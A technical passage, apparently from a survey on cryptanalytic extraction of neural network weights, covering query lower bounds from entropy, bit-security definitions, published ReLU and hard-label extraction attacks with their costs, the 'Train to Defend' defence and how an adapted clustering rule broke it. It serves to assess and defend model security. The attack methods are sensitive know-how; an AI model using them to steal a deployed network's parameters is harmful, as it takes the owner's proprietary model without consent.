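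The count is more useful for queries, where it gives a lower bound. Suppose that all $2^B$ keys are equally likely, that each answer has at most $b$ bits, and that the attacker stops after $q$ queries. There are then at most $2^{bq}$ possible sequences of answers. The attacker's final guess depends on the sequence received, so the attack can end in at most $2^{bq}$ different guesses, each of which is right for one key. It follows that

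$$\Pr[\text{exact recovery}] \le 2^{\,bq-B}.$$

Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help the attacker, because it doesn't increase the number of possible sequences. Choosing at random does not help either, since a randomised attack is a mixture of attacks that each obey the bound.

A two-class label gives at most one bit. If the parameters of the running example were uniformly random 64-bit patterns, exact recovery would take at least about 6.4 million label queries, or $2^{22.6}$. With 10 fewer queries, the chance of success would be at most 1 in 1,024. An attacker who sees 64-bit raw outputs would need at least 100,352 queries, or about $2^{16.6}$. If the service instead returns a confidence score rounded to four decimal places, each query has 10,001 possible answers and gives at most 13.3 bits, so the attacker would need at least about 483,000 queries.

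These minimums assume that every answer is as informative as possible, but in practice most are not. After 785 well-chosen queries in a region where no neuron of the running example switches, the attacker can predict every other output there, so more queries in that region add no information. Carlini and colleagues' attack on this network used about 30 times the minimum for raw outputs.

A low minimum number of queries also doesn't mean that the computation is easy. For a good cipher with a 128-bit key, two known blocks are normally enough to single out the key, but finding it still takes about $2^{128}$ steps as far as anyone knows. The secret-bit count gives a lower bound on the number of queries and an upper bound on the computation time.

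Within those limits, the count is useful. It takes a minute to compute, and a small value shows that an attacker can find the parameters by brute force. For example, a layer with nine kernel entries of 4 bits each contains only 36 secret bits, so an attacker could try all 69 billion possibilities on an ordinary computer. A large value at least shows that brute force will not work, so a successful attack must exploit the structure of the network. The query bound, if its assumptions hold, also remains valid even if someone improves on the best known attack.

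The bound can also help an owner who limits queries. If a service gives each customer at most 10,000 labels, each customer receives at most 10,000 bits, which is 0.16 percent of the count for the running example. No single customer can then recover the parameters exactly, again assuming they are uniformly random. But the limit protects only against exact recovery. Jagielski and colleagues needed just 250 queries for their house-number copy, and if each answer was one of ten labels, the 250 answers contained at most 830 bits.

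Requiring less precision also lowers the bound. Chen and colleagues remark that even a few bits of each parameter add up to a large number of secret bits when $m$ is large. At 8 bits per parameter, the running example still has about 803,000 bits to recover. They are right that the task is large, but a copy can behave much like the victim without matching its parameters even to that precision.

### Why the bound needs entropy

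Suppose the owner of a BF16 network converts every weight to a 64-bit number. The file becomes four times as large, but the last 45 fraction bits of each weight are all zero, so an attacker who knows about the conversion has no extra bits to recover. There are still at most 1.6 million unknown bits, and this count doesn't rule out an attack with 2 million labels. Counting stored bits instead would suggest that exact recovery needs 6.4 million labels.

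The right quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain someone is about a value before learning it. If the possible values have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A value with $2^k$ equally likely possibilities has $k$ bits of entropy, and uneven probabilities reduce the entropy. The number of bits used to store the parameters is therefore only an upper bound on their entropy. It can't establish a lower bound on queries, because the actual entropy may be far smaller.

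Extraction is closely related to lossless compression, which shrinks a file so that it can be restored exactly. If an attack always recovers the victim network, the answers it receives are enough to reconstruct the network, so they are a lossless encoding of it. By Shannon's coding theorem, such an encoding needs at least $H$ bits on average. The attack must therefore receive at least $H$ bits of answers on average, whatever the network's stored size.

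Uniformly random bits are a poor description of a trained network. A random 64-bit pattern is equally likely to have any exponent, so its size can be anywhere from about $10^{-308}$ to $10^{308}$. Many trained weights have absolute values between 0.001 and 1, but only about one random pattern in 200 falls in that range. In a network whose weights were random bit patterns, the largest weights would outweigh the smallest so heavily that many of the secret bits would never affect an output.

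### Measured entropy of trained weights

In work on model compression, Zhang and colleagues computed the entropy of each field of the BF16 weights in several large language models. The sign and fraction bits were close to random, but the eight exponent bits had an entropy of only about 2.6 bits, and only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred. By giving common exponents shorter codes, they stored each weight in about 11 bits, which cut a model with 405 billion parameters from 812 to 551 gigabytes without changing any output.

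Most of this saving comes from the bell-shaped distribution of the weights. The exponent records only which power-of-two band a weight falls in. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, about 30 percent of values are between 0.5 and 1 in absolute size, 27 percent between 1 and 2, and 19 percent between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further band towards zero holds about half as many values as the one before, and almost no values are above 4. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a Gaussian rounded to BF16 has an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits and a total entropy of 10.464 bits out of 16. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) derives a range of 1.6 to 2.67 bits for the exponents of Gaussian-like weights.

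The exponent entropy measured in real models is at the top of that range or above it. *ZipServ* (2026) reports 2.57 to 2.74 bits for three language models. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.69 to 3.35 bits across the models measured, and 6.97 bits of entropy in the 7-bit fraction. Trained weights include more extreme values than a Gaussian does, which spreads the exponents out. In total, a BF16 weight considered by itself seems to have about 10.5 to 11.3 bits of entropy.

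None of these measurements comes from a digit classifier, but the Gaussian can stand in for one. If the 100,352 unknown numbers in the running example were Gaussian and stored in BF16, their entropy would be about 1.05 million bits, and exact recovery would need about $2^{20}$ labels on average instead of $2^{20.6}$. In 64-bit storage, each number would have about 55.5 bits of entropy because the 45 extra fraction bits are nearly random, and the minimum would be about $2^{22.4}$ labels instead of $2^{22.6}$. *ZipNN* (2024) reports a matching pattern in real models, where compression saves about 33 percent of the space for BF16 weights but only 17 percent for 32-bit ones. The correction is thus modest for ordinary weights, but some models in the same study had been rounded after training, and their files shrank by up to 55 percent. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025)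 finds that 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point weights can also be compressed, because their exponents contain redundancy.

Measuring entropy weight by weight can be misleading because it ignores relations between the weights. Bravo and colleagues found that grouping neighbouring exponents in fours lowered the entropy by 0.016 to 0.429 bits per exponent, so neighbours are not quite independent. There may be other relations that no compressor has yet exploited. Successful compression gives only an upper bound on the entropy, but a lower bound on the number of queries requires a lower bound on the entropy.

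The result also depends on how the owner has scaled the neurons. Zhu and colleagues show that multiplying all the weights by the same power of two shifts every exponent equally and leaves their entropy unchanged. But the owner of the running example could scale the incoming weights by sixteen different powers of two, each for eight of the neurons, and adjust the outgoing weights so that the network still computes the same function. If the incoming weights were Gaussian to begin with, the entropy of their pooled exponents would rise from about 2.5 bits to at least 4, which seems to add some 146,000 secret bits. Specifying which power each neuron uses, however, takes only 4 bits per neuron, or 512 bits in total. An assessor should therefore put the network into a standard form before measuring.

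### Information held per parameter

Separate research on how much a network can memorise gives a lower bound on the entropy, at least for some networks. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style language models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They measured how many bits the trained model saved in encoding the data, and enlarged the dataset until the saving stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

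Morris and colleagues also show that a model can't memorise more bits than the entropy of its trained parameters. Their models memorised about 3.5 bits per parameter, so the entropy was at least that high. Compression results for other BF16 models put the upper bound near 11 bits per parameter. Because Morris and colleagues measured memorisation through the models' predictions, rewriting a model's parameters without changing its function would not affect the lower bound. The largest BF16 model in that series, with 6.86 million parameters, memorised about 25 million bits. An attacker who knew nothing of the random training data would need at least that many bits of answers, on average, to recover the model's function exactly.

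Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised this capacity only from an average of 3.51 bits to 3.83, so most of the extra bits apparently don't increase how much the model can memorize. They are still part of the key for exact recovery, but an attacker who wants a copy that behaves like the victim has little reason to recover them.

Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites that figure alongside Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which they obtained from synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for another family of transformers, trained on random labels. For the running example, the range from 0.78 to 3.6 would give totals between about 78,000 and 361,000 bits. These totals are only illustrative, because all the estimates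 come from transformers trained on artificial data and the running example is a small classifier trained on real images.

### The most likely guess

Entropy is an average, so it can be high even when one guess is very likely to be right. Suppose an owner tosses a coin and deploys a well-known public network on heads, or one with uniformly random 64-bit parameters on tails. For a network the size of the running example, the entropy is about 3.2 million bits, but an attacker who guesses the public network will be right half the time without sending any queries.

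For this reason cryptographers rate keys by their min-entropy,

$$H_{\min} = -\log_2 p_{\max},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely key. In the coin example it is 1 bit. The earlier counting argument works for any distribution if one replaces $B$ with $H_{\min}$. The attack still has at most $2^{bq}$ possible guesses, and none of them is right with a probability above $p_{\max}$, so the chance of exact recovery is at most $2^{\,bq-H_{\min}}$.

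Min-entropy is never higher than entropy. In the models that *ZipServ* covers, the three most common exponents account for more than 67 percent of the weights. The most common one must therefore account for at least 22 percent, so the min-entropy of an exponent is at most about 2.2 bits, compared with an entropy of 2.57 to 2.74 bits. For a whole Gaussian weight in BF16, the min-entropy is about 9.1 bits. If the unknown numbers in the running example were independent and Gaussian, an attacker would need about 909,000 labels for an even chance of exact recovery, which is not far below the figure from entropy. The gap between min-entropy and entropy becomes serious when one particular network is much more likely than the rest, as in the coin example.

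### What the attacker already knows

The probabilities in these formulas describe the attacker's uncertainty, so the same network can have different entropies for different attackers. An attacker who knows the form of the convolutional layer described earlier has 576 bits to find, 64 for each kernel entry. An attacker who assumes it is a fully connected layer with independent, uniformly distributed weights has nearly 34 million bits to find.

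Fine-tuning, in which an owner trains an existing model further for a new purpose, is a more common case. *ZipLLM* (2025) compares fine-tuned language models with their base models bit by bit and finds the differences so small that storing a fine-tuned model as a list of changes takes far less space. The ZipNN study also found that the difference between two similar models compresses much better than either model alone. If the base model is public, the attacker can start from it too, so the secret is closer to the compressed size of the changes than to that of the whole model. A count based on all $m$ parameters may then be far too high.

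Knowledge of the training process could reduce the secret even further. Carlini and colleagues note that training the same model again gives different parameters. Part of the variation comes from the random starting weights and example order, which software usually generates from a short number called a seed. Suppose that the running example's owner used a 32-bit seed on hardware that repeats its calculations exactly, and that the attacker knows everything about the training except the seed. The training data, MNIST, is already public. There would then be at most $2^{32}$ possible networks, about 4.3 billion, and the information bound would fall to 32 labels. The attacker might still have to repeat the training billions of times to find the right network. A compressor given only the finished weights would not have this information and would still need about a million bits to store them if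 they were Gaussian and in BF16.

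## Comparing the bit count with the cost of known attacks

People can solve a simple substitution cipher with pencil and paper, even though its key is about 88 bits long. The key is a reordering of the alphabet, so there are 26!, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$, possible keys. A computer that tested a billion keys a second would need about 13 billion years to try them all. People instead identify one letter at a time, starting with the most common symbol, which in a long English text usually stands for E, and every letter they find makes the next one easier.

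Cryptographers distinguish the length of a key from its security level, which measures how much work the best known attack takes. In *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an algorithm's security strength as $N$ bits if breaking it takes about $2^N$ operations. NIST rates the AES cipher with a 128-bit key at 128 bits, because no known attack is much faster than trying every key. It rates a 2048-bit key for RSA, a widely used public-key system, at only 112 bits, because an attacker can factor a public number instead of guessing the key.

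The secret-bit count $64(m-n)$ is a key length. To find out how well it measures security, an assessor has to compare it with the resources that attacks on real networks have required.

### From an attack to a security level

An attack can be fast but unreliable, so its rating has to include its chance of success. Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the Bit Security of Cryptographic Primitives*, proposed a definition that covers both search games, in which the attacker has to find something such as a key, and decision games, in which the attacker has to say which of two cases holds. They allow the attacker to decline to answer. Suppose attacker $A$ runs for $T$ steps, gives an answer with probability $\alpha$, and is right with probability $\beta$ when answering. The security level is then

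$$\min_A \log_2 \frac{T}{\text{adv}}, \qquad \text{adv} = \alpha\beta \ \text{(search)}, \qquad \text{adv} = \alpha(2\beta-1)^2 \ \text{(decision)}.$$

In a search game, the advantage is the overall chance of success. An attack that takes $2^{20}$ steps and succeeds once in 1,024 attempts is rated at 30 bits, which matches the average of $2^{30}$ steps needed to repeat it until it works.

In a decision game, tossing a coin gives $\beta = 1/2$ and an advantage of zero. An attacker who always answers and is right with probability $1/2 + 1/2048$ has an advantage of $(1/1024)^2 = 2^{-20}$, so an attack of $2^{20}$ steps corresponds to 40 bits. The formula squares the bias because it takes about $1/\delta^2$ trials to detect a bias of $\delta$. If the attacker answers only once in 1,024 attempts but is always right when it does, the count is 30 bits for the same number of steps.

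In *Bit Security as Computational Cost for Winning Games with High Probability*, Watanabe and Yasunaga (2021) defined bit security differently, as the total computation needed to run an attacker repeatedly until the combined attack almost certainly wins. In 2023 they showed that the two definitions are essentially equivalent if attackers may decline to answer in both. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024) gave a simpler proof in *Bit Security*.

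The minimum in the formula covers every possible attacker, including those nobody has thought of. A published attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the security level.

Extraction is a search game once someone has fixed how close the copy must be, so the rating of a reliable attack is $\log_2 T$. For the running example, Carlini and colleagues needed $2^{21.5}$ queries and less than an hour in 2020. If their computer performed ten billion simple operations a second for the whole hour, it performed about $2^{45}$ operations. Ciphers are usually rated in runs of the cipher, and the corresponding unit here is one evaluation of the network. An evaluation takes about 100,000 multiplications, or $2^{16.6}$, so the hour of computation equals about $2^{28}$ evaluations. The network has a secret-bit count of 6,422,528, but its security level against an attacker who sees raw outputs is at most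 28 or 45 bits, depending on the unit.

The same attack extracted a 10-10-10-1 network, which has a secret-bit count of 12,160, with $2^{16}$ queries. The running example has 528 times as many secret bits but requires only 45 times as many queries. The size of the secret is a multiplicative factor in the work this attack requires, whereas in exhaustive search it is the exponent.

The comparison should also list queries and computing time separately, because the owner of a service controls only the queries. With a cap of 10,000 queries a day, an attacker would need almost ten months to collect $2^{21.5}$ answers, even though the computation takes no more than an hour.

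### The published attacks

Most attacks on ReLU networks recover the layers in order, each in two stages. The attacker first recovers each neuron's incoming weights and bias up to an unknown factor, then finds the factor's sign, which determines which side of the switching surface the neuron is active on. The factor's size doesn't matter, because rescaling the neuron's outgoing weights can compensate for it.

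The 2020 attack handled the weights efficiently, but in the general case it had to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer with 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ combinations. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) found ways to recover the signs without this search, mostly one neuron at a time. On an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, they recovered all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes using a 256-core computer. At ten billion operations a second per core, that is about $2^{52}$ operations. Rating the sign step for the same network by the best attack of 2020 would have given more than 256 bits.

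This experiment did not recover a whole network. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that it assumed the weights were already known up to sign, while the existing method for finding them failed in practice beyond the third layer. They repaired that method and carried out what they describe as the first end-to-end extraction in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Their networks had eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each.

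Attacks that use only labels developed in the same order. The 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues takes time exponential in the number of neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues removed the exponential step in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2025) and reported extracting a classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons. Their experiments also left out parts of a real attack. According to Ito, Miura and Todo, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the sign recovery on trained networks read the victim's internal states directly, which an attacker with oracle access cannot do. A later version of the 2025 paper includes a complete attack from labels alone, but on an artificial, untrained network.

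Ito and colleagues then extracted trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons from labels alone. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, made weight recovery much faster and extended it to convolutional networks with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image.

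The table lists these attacks with the size of the network and the cost. $m$ counts only weights, to match the published figure for the running example. For the networks of Ito and colleagues, $m$ is calculated assuming full-size images and ten classes. Nearly all these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any input, and that the victim computes in 64-bit arithmetic.

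| Attack | Feedback | Network | $m$ | $n$ | Secret bits | Cost | Extent and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw output | 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 20 | 12,160 | $2^{16}$ queries | Whole network |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw output | 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 128 | 6.4 million | $2^{21.5}$ queries, under an hour | Whole network |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Raw output or all scores | 3072-256×8-10 | 1,247,744 | 2,048 | 79.7 million | 32 minutes on 256 cores | Signs only, with weights known up to sign |
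| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Raw output | 784-8×8-1 | 6,728 | 64 | 426,496 | Polynomial | Almost all weights |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Label, two classes | 1024-2-2-1 | 2,054 | 4 | 131,200 | About $2^{24}$ steps by their formula | Whole network |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2025 | Label | 3072-256×3-64-10 | 934,528 | 832 | 59.8 million | Polynomial | Some steps used the victim's internal states |
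| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Label | 64-64×4-10 | 17,024 | 256 | 1.1 million | $2^{30.8}$ queries, 4.2 hours for the second layer | Weights up to sign in two layers and part of a third |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Label | Six hidden layers of 16 | About 14,000 | 96 | About 0.9 million | No queries for the signs beyond those for the weights | All neurons except dead and nearly dead ones |

The secret-bit count is a poor guide to the cost of these attacks. The most striking case is the 2024 label attack, whose computing time Chen and colleagues estimate at about

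$$n \times 2^{\,n^2+n+k}$$

steps for a network with $k$ hidden layers. The formula does not contain $m$. A network with 100,000 inputs and two hidden neurons has 12.8 million secret bits, but the formula gives only $2^8$ steps, though each step would involve long lists of numbers. For the 10-10-10-1 network, with its 12,160 secret bits, it gives about $2^{426}$. An owner who ranked these two networks by secret bits would have ranked them the wrong way round for this attack.

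For the running example, the formula gives about $2^{16{,}520}$ steps, so the best label-only attack in 2024 was infeasible, even though the attack using raw outputs took less than an hour. This figure became obsolete within a year. Carlini and colleagues describe the number of queries in the 2024 attack as polynomial, but Chen and colleagues' own estimate includes a factor of $2^n$.

An improved attack can also lower the query count. Rolnick and Kording's earlier method needed $2^{22}$ queries for the 10-10-10-1 network, 64 times as many as the 2020 attack. On a 10-20-20-1 network, the earlier method failed in ten attempts when allowed $2^{25}$ queries, while the 2020 attack succeeded with $2^{17.1}$.

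### Why the costs add up instead of multiplying

When a neuron in the running example switches, the jump in the output's slope depends only on that neuron, so an attacker who sees raw outputs can learn about it without knowing anything about the other 127. The attacker can read the ratios of that neuron's 784 weights directly from the jump instead of guessing the weights. Repeating this for every neuron takes about 128 times as much work as doing it once.

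A secret is much easier to find when each part can be checked separately. For a lock with 128 dials of ten positions each, a thief who can test only the whole combination faces $10^{128}$ possibilities, but 1,280 trials are enough if each dial clicks at its correct position.

Like a neural network, a block cipher alternates linear and nonlinear steps, but its designers make sure that changing even one input bit disturbs many nonlinear components at once. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) contrast this with a ReLU network, which is linear until a neuron switches on or off. They consider this local linearity one of the main reasons polynomial-time attacks are possible.

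Measurements support the idea that the work in an attack is additive. *Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) reports results from running an attack by Foerster et al. (2024) on 13 networks with 784 inputs and one output. The attack combines the 2020 method for recovering weights with the later method for recovering signs. The table gives the average results for five of the networks, all trained on handwritten digits. The weight and bit counts follow from the architectures.

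| Hidden layers | Weights | Secret bits | Hidden neurons | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of width 8 | 6,344 | 404,992 | 16 | 0.66 million | 14 minutes |
| 2 of width 16 | 12,816 | 818,176 | 32 | 1.16 million | 23 minutes |
| 3 of width 16 | 13,072 | 833,536 | 48 | 1.91 million | 46 minutes |
| 8 of width 16 | 14,352 | 910,336 | 128 | 5.65 million | 3.1 hours |
| 2 of width 64 | 54,336 | 3,469,312 | 128 | 5.45 million | 1.8 hours |

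The attack used nearly the same number of queries on the last two networks, which each have 128 hidden neurons, although one has almost four times as many secret bits as the other. On all 13 networks, it used about 35,000 to 47,000 queries per hidden neuron, so the number of queries grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. The number of keys to try grows much faster with key length, squaring when the length doubles.

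This rule of thumb holds only for networks with 784 inputs, since a neuron with more inputs has more weights to find. The 2020 attack used about 3,300 queries per neuron on the 10-10-10-1 network and about 23,000 on the running example. The figure for eight hidden layers may also make the attack look more effective than it is. Kurian and Aysu count that network as extracted, but Liu and colleagues report that the attack by Foerster and co-authors could not recover weights beyond the third layer.

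The sign search of 2020 was the exception. Each neuron's sign is a single bit, but the attacker could only test guesses for a whole layer at once, so every additional neuron doubled the work. The 2023 method finds the signs one neuron at a time, so the total work is again the sum of the work for each neuron.

### What makes a network expensive to extract

The difficulty of an attack depends partly on the network's depth, not just its number of parameters. When Kurian and Aysu's networks go from two to eight hidden layers of width 16, the number of weights rises by only 12 percent, but the attack needs almost five times as many queries and takes eight times as long. Most of the increase comes from the additional neurons, though each neuron also takes about twice as long in the deeper network.

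Depth also magnifies errors. Carlini and colleagues found in 2020 that the basic form of their attack recovered first-layer weights with an error of about $10^{-6}$. The attacker uses those weights to work out what the second layer receives, and by that layer the error had grown to about $10^{-4}$, enough in some cases to prevent recovery of the third layer. They then used the first estimate to choose better inputs and measured again, which reduced the relative error of a layer's weights from about $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$ or less. Extracting a deeper network therefore requires more precision in both the victim's answers and the attack's arithmetic.

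Liu and colleagues found two further problems in deep networks that extra precision alone would not solve. A change in the input passes only through active neurons, so the attacker can vary the inputs of a deep layer in fewer independent directions than the layer has weights to find. The resulting equations have more than one solution, and the older attack accepted a wrong one. It also sometimes treated a neuron in a later layer as part of the layer under attack. After correcting both problems, Liu and colleagues recovered almost all the weights of their eight-layer networks. But the relative error was below 0.036 percent on only 73 percent of the input space, so even a successful attack on a deep network may produce a much less exact copy than the one Carlini and colleagues made of the running example.

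The number of queries an attack needs also depends on the kind of feedback it gets. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network for reading digits, and its two convolutional layers have 2,550 kernel weights. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues (2026), an earlier attack recovered these layers from raw outputs with $2^{27.3}$ queries, while their own attack used labels and needed $2^{31}$, about 13 times as many. The label attack took less time, 12.7 hours compared with 42.1, but the times come from separate papers. Both attacks needed many more queries than Carlini and colleagues used on the running example, even though that network has about 40 times as many weights.

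An owner can disrupt the 2020 method by rounding the raw outputs, because the method relies on tiny differences between them. But *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by Noman and co-authors that gets around rounding by comparing inputs that lie further apart, so that the differences in output are large enough to survive.

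Hiding the architecture of a fully connected network does little to protect it, and the choice of activation function no longer protects it much either. The attacks of 2020 and 2023 could not handle smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which have no sharp bend to detect. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on networks that use the sigmoid, GELU, SiLU and several other functions. These functions curve only in a narrow region and are almost straight elsewhere, so the attacker can compare the nearly linear zones on either side. For several of these functions, recovering the weights up to sign is easier than with ReLU. The attacker can also identify an unknown activation function from the outputs.

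An attacker with physical access to the hardware may not need to query the network. Carlini and colleagues mention an attack that recovers a network from the traces its computation leaves in a processor's cache, though much less precisely than their own attack does. An owner whose network runs on other people's devices therefore needs to assess this risk separately.

### The dispute over polynomial time

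A polynomial-time attack still has to find an input at which each neuron switches between inactive and active, and some neurons hardly ever switch. A dead neuron doesn't hinder the attack, because it contributes nothing to the output. A neuron that is always active, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, is more of a problem. It passes a weighted sum to the next layer on every input but never produces the bend that would reveal its weights.

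In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected the next layer's linear step to absorb a neuron that is almost always active, with very little loss of accuracy. They found no such neurons in their trained networks. In their 2025 label-only attack, Carlini and colleagues also considered such neurons rare.

Ito and colleagues disagree on both points. In trained networks with high accuracy, they found neurons that stayed in the same state through many queries, and the number of queries needed to see some of them switch grew exponentially with depth. They also argue that the attacker can't ignore a persistent neuron. The attacker needs that neuron's contribution to calculate the next layer's input correctly, so one missing neuron can stop the attack. They conclude that the 2025 method is not always polynomial, because it tacitly assumes that an attacker can find a switching point for every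 neuron with a polynomial number of queries.

But this doesn't prove that such networks are hard to extract, and Ito and colleagues offer an easier way around the obstacle. Their cross-layer extraction uses switching points in the next layer, which are easier to find, to work out what the persistent neuron contributes while it is active, so it doesn't need that neuron to switch. The copy gives the same outputs as the victim as long as the neuron stays active.

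Whether extraction takes polynomial time therefore depends partly on how exact the copy has to be. Suppose a neuron is inactive on one random input in $2^{40}$. An attacker who sends random inputs would need about a trillion queries to see it switch once. A copy that treats the neuron as always active will be wrong on about one random input in a trillion. The attacker has to make those trillion queries if success is defined as equality on every input, but not if the definition allows rare errors. The number of queries needed for this last step is a poor measure of the danger to the owner, unless the rare inputs matter or an attacker can find them some other way.

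Knowing that an attack runs in polynomial time does not tell a network's owner whether it is practical. The 2025 label-only attack, which is polynomial, collects many points on the decision boundary where a neuron switches on or off, then compares them in pairs to sort them by neuron. Carlini and colleagues excluded the sorting time from their results and said that sorting would take weeks without optimisation. From timings on a small sample, Chen and colleagues estimate that sorting 100,000 points for the first layer of the 832-neuron network would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years. Their own method, also polynomial, recovered that layer's weights, up to sign, in 6.4 hours, though they used the victim's internal gradients to find the points.

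### A defence and its break

Kurian and Aysu measured the cost of attacking unprotected networks in order to test a defence, which they describe as the first designed against this type of extraction. An attack on a layer works by separating its neurons, so they trained networks whose neurons were harder to tell apart. Training normally adjusts the parameters to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. They added a second term to it:

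$$\text{loss} = \text{original loss} + \lambda \sum (p_i - p_j)^2$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the weights of two neurons in the same layer, the sum covers selected pairs of neurons, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pulls them together. If two neurons had identical weights and biases, they would switch at the same inputs, and the change in slope there would mix their contributions. The defence only alters training, so it adds no overhead when the network is in use. Kurian and Aysu argue that protecting the first layer is enough because the attack proceeds layer by layer.

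The attack extracted the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours. It failed to extract the protected networks, which had the same architectures, within the 48 hours that Kurian and Aysu allowed. Protection changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction. It left $m$, $n$ and the secret-bit count unchanged, but the measured attack time rose at least twelvefold.

The attack had previously taken 3.1 hours on the network with eight hidden layers, so its failure to finish in 48 hours means that the time rose by a factor of at least 15, which adds about 4 bits to the security level. For the smallest network, the factor is about 200, or almost 8 bits. A longer test could have raised these figures, but only against the same attack. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that their defence does not improve theoretical security and that the attack remains polynomial.

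They also made a calculation that does not depend on a time limit. For each pair of neurons, they estimated the share of inputs on which exactly one is active, and took this as the attacker's chance of separating the two. For the pair that differed most in the eight-layer network, the chance fell from 0.74 to 0.0017. This assumes the attacker picks inputs at random, but a real attacker can search for inputs on which the neurons differ.

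In 2026 Wu and colleagues examined why the attack had failed. They took the public versions of six protected networks and made small steps in 1,571 directions from each switching point that the attack had found in the first layer. If the defence had worked as intended, many of these steps would have switched two or more neurons together. No step of up to about 0.00003 did so on any of the six networks. At 0.0001, only one network had any such cases, 15 in about 300,000 steps. The neurons had similar weights but still switched at separate places, so the attacker's measurements of each were sound.

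The errors arose afterwards, when the attack grouped the measurements that belonged to the same neuron. It treated two lists of weights as a match if enough entries agreed. For 784 inputs, ten matching entries were enough, regardless of the other 774. In the protected networks, different neurons often had ten similar weights. The attack also linked measurements in chains, so a single false match could merge two neurons. In the protected network with two layers of width 64, it made 50,074 false links and mixed up all 64 first-layer neurons. It made no false links in unprotected networks of the same widths.

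Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with a search for a single scale at which all the weights agree, followed by a check that the biases agree at the same scale. With this change, the attack went from recovering none of the first-layer neurons' weights to recovering all of them, up to sign, on all six networks, with a relative error of at most $2^{-22}$. They did not find the signs or attack the later layers, so they did not show a complete extraction. But the attack did expose the weights of the first layer, which Kurian and Aysu had relied on to protect the rest.

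These networks had the same parameters in the failed attack and the successful one. The 48 hours reflected a flaw in one program's matching rule. Before treating a failed attack as evidence of difficulty, an owner should therefore ask whether the attacker knew about the defence and had adapted the method to it. Even if an adapted attack fails, only a proof of hardness can give a lower bound on the work that another attack would need.

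## Measuring how close the copy is to the original

The effort an attack takes means little unless we also know how close the copy is to the original. Attacks on ReLU networks have produced copies ranging from nearly exact to close on only part of the input space.

Carlini and colleagues describe closeness with two numbers. They call $f$ and $g$ $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set $S$ of inputs if

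$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error tolerance, and $\delta$ is the share of inputs on which the error may exceed $\varepsilon$. Setting $\delta$ to zero bounds the worst-case error by $\varepsilon$. ReLU networks are continuous, so if the error exceeded $\varepsilon$ at one input, it would also exceed $\varepsilon$ at nearby inputs, and together these would make up a positive share of $S$.

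The definition does not limit how large the errors can be within the share $\delta$. A copy that is off by a million on one input in a billion and exact on the rest is $(0, 10^{-9})$-equivalent to the victim. Its average error is 0.001 and its worst error is a million. The worst error matters if someone has a reason to look for the bad inputs, and otherwise the average does.

### Which inputs count

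The set $S$ and the way of drawing inputs from it can matter more than $\varepsilon$. Carlini and colleagues don't name a distribution, so presumably every point of $S$ is equally likely. In their introduction, $S$ is the cube of inputs whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1. In their results section, it is a ball whose radius equals the network's input dimension, which they chose because it is large enough to reach both sides of every neuron.

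In the running example, the farthest corner of the cube is 28 units from the origin, but 98 percent of the ball lies more than 780 units from it. A claim can therefore hold for nearly all of the ball without holding for any image.

Even the cube is a poor substitute for digits. A random point in it looks like television static, with an average pixel value very close to 0.5, while MNIST digits are mostly black and average about 0.13. The chance that a random point averages below 0.2 is less than $10^{-60}$, so a copy could have an exception rate of $10^{-9}$ and still be wrong on every handwritten digit. An assessor who cares about digits has to test on digits, but the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set are far too few to confirm an error rate near one in a billion.

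### The figures for the running example

Carlini and colleagues compare their copy of the 784-128-1 network with one made by the earlier attack of Jagielski and colleagues.

| Measure | Earlier attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
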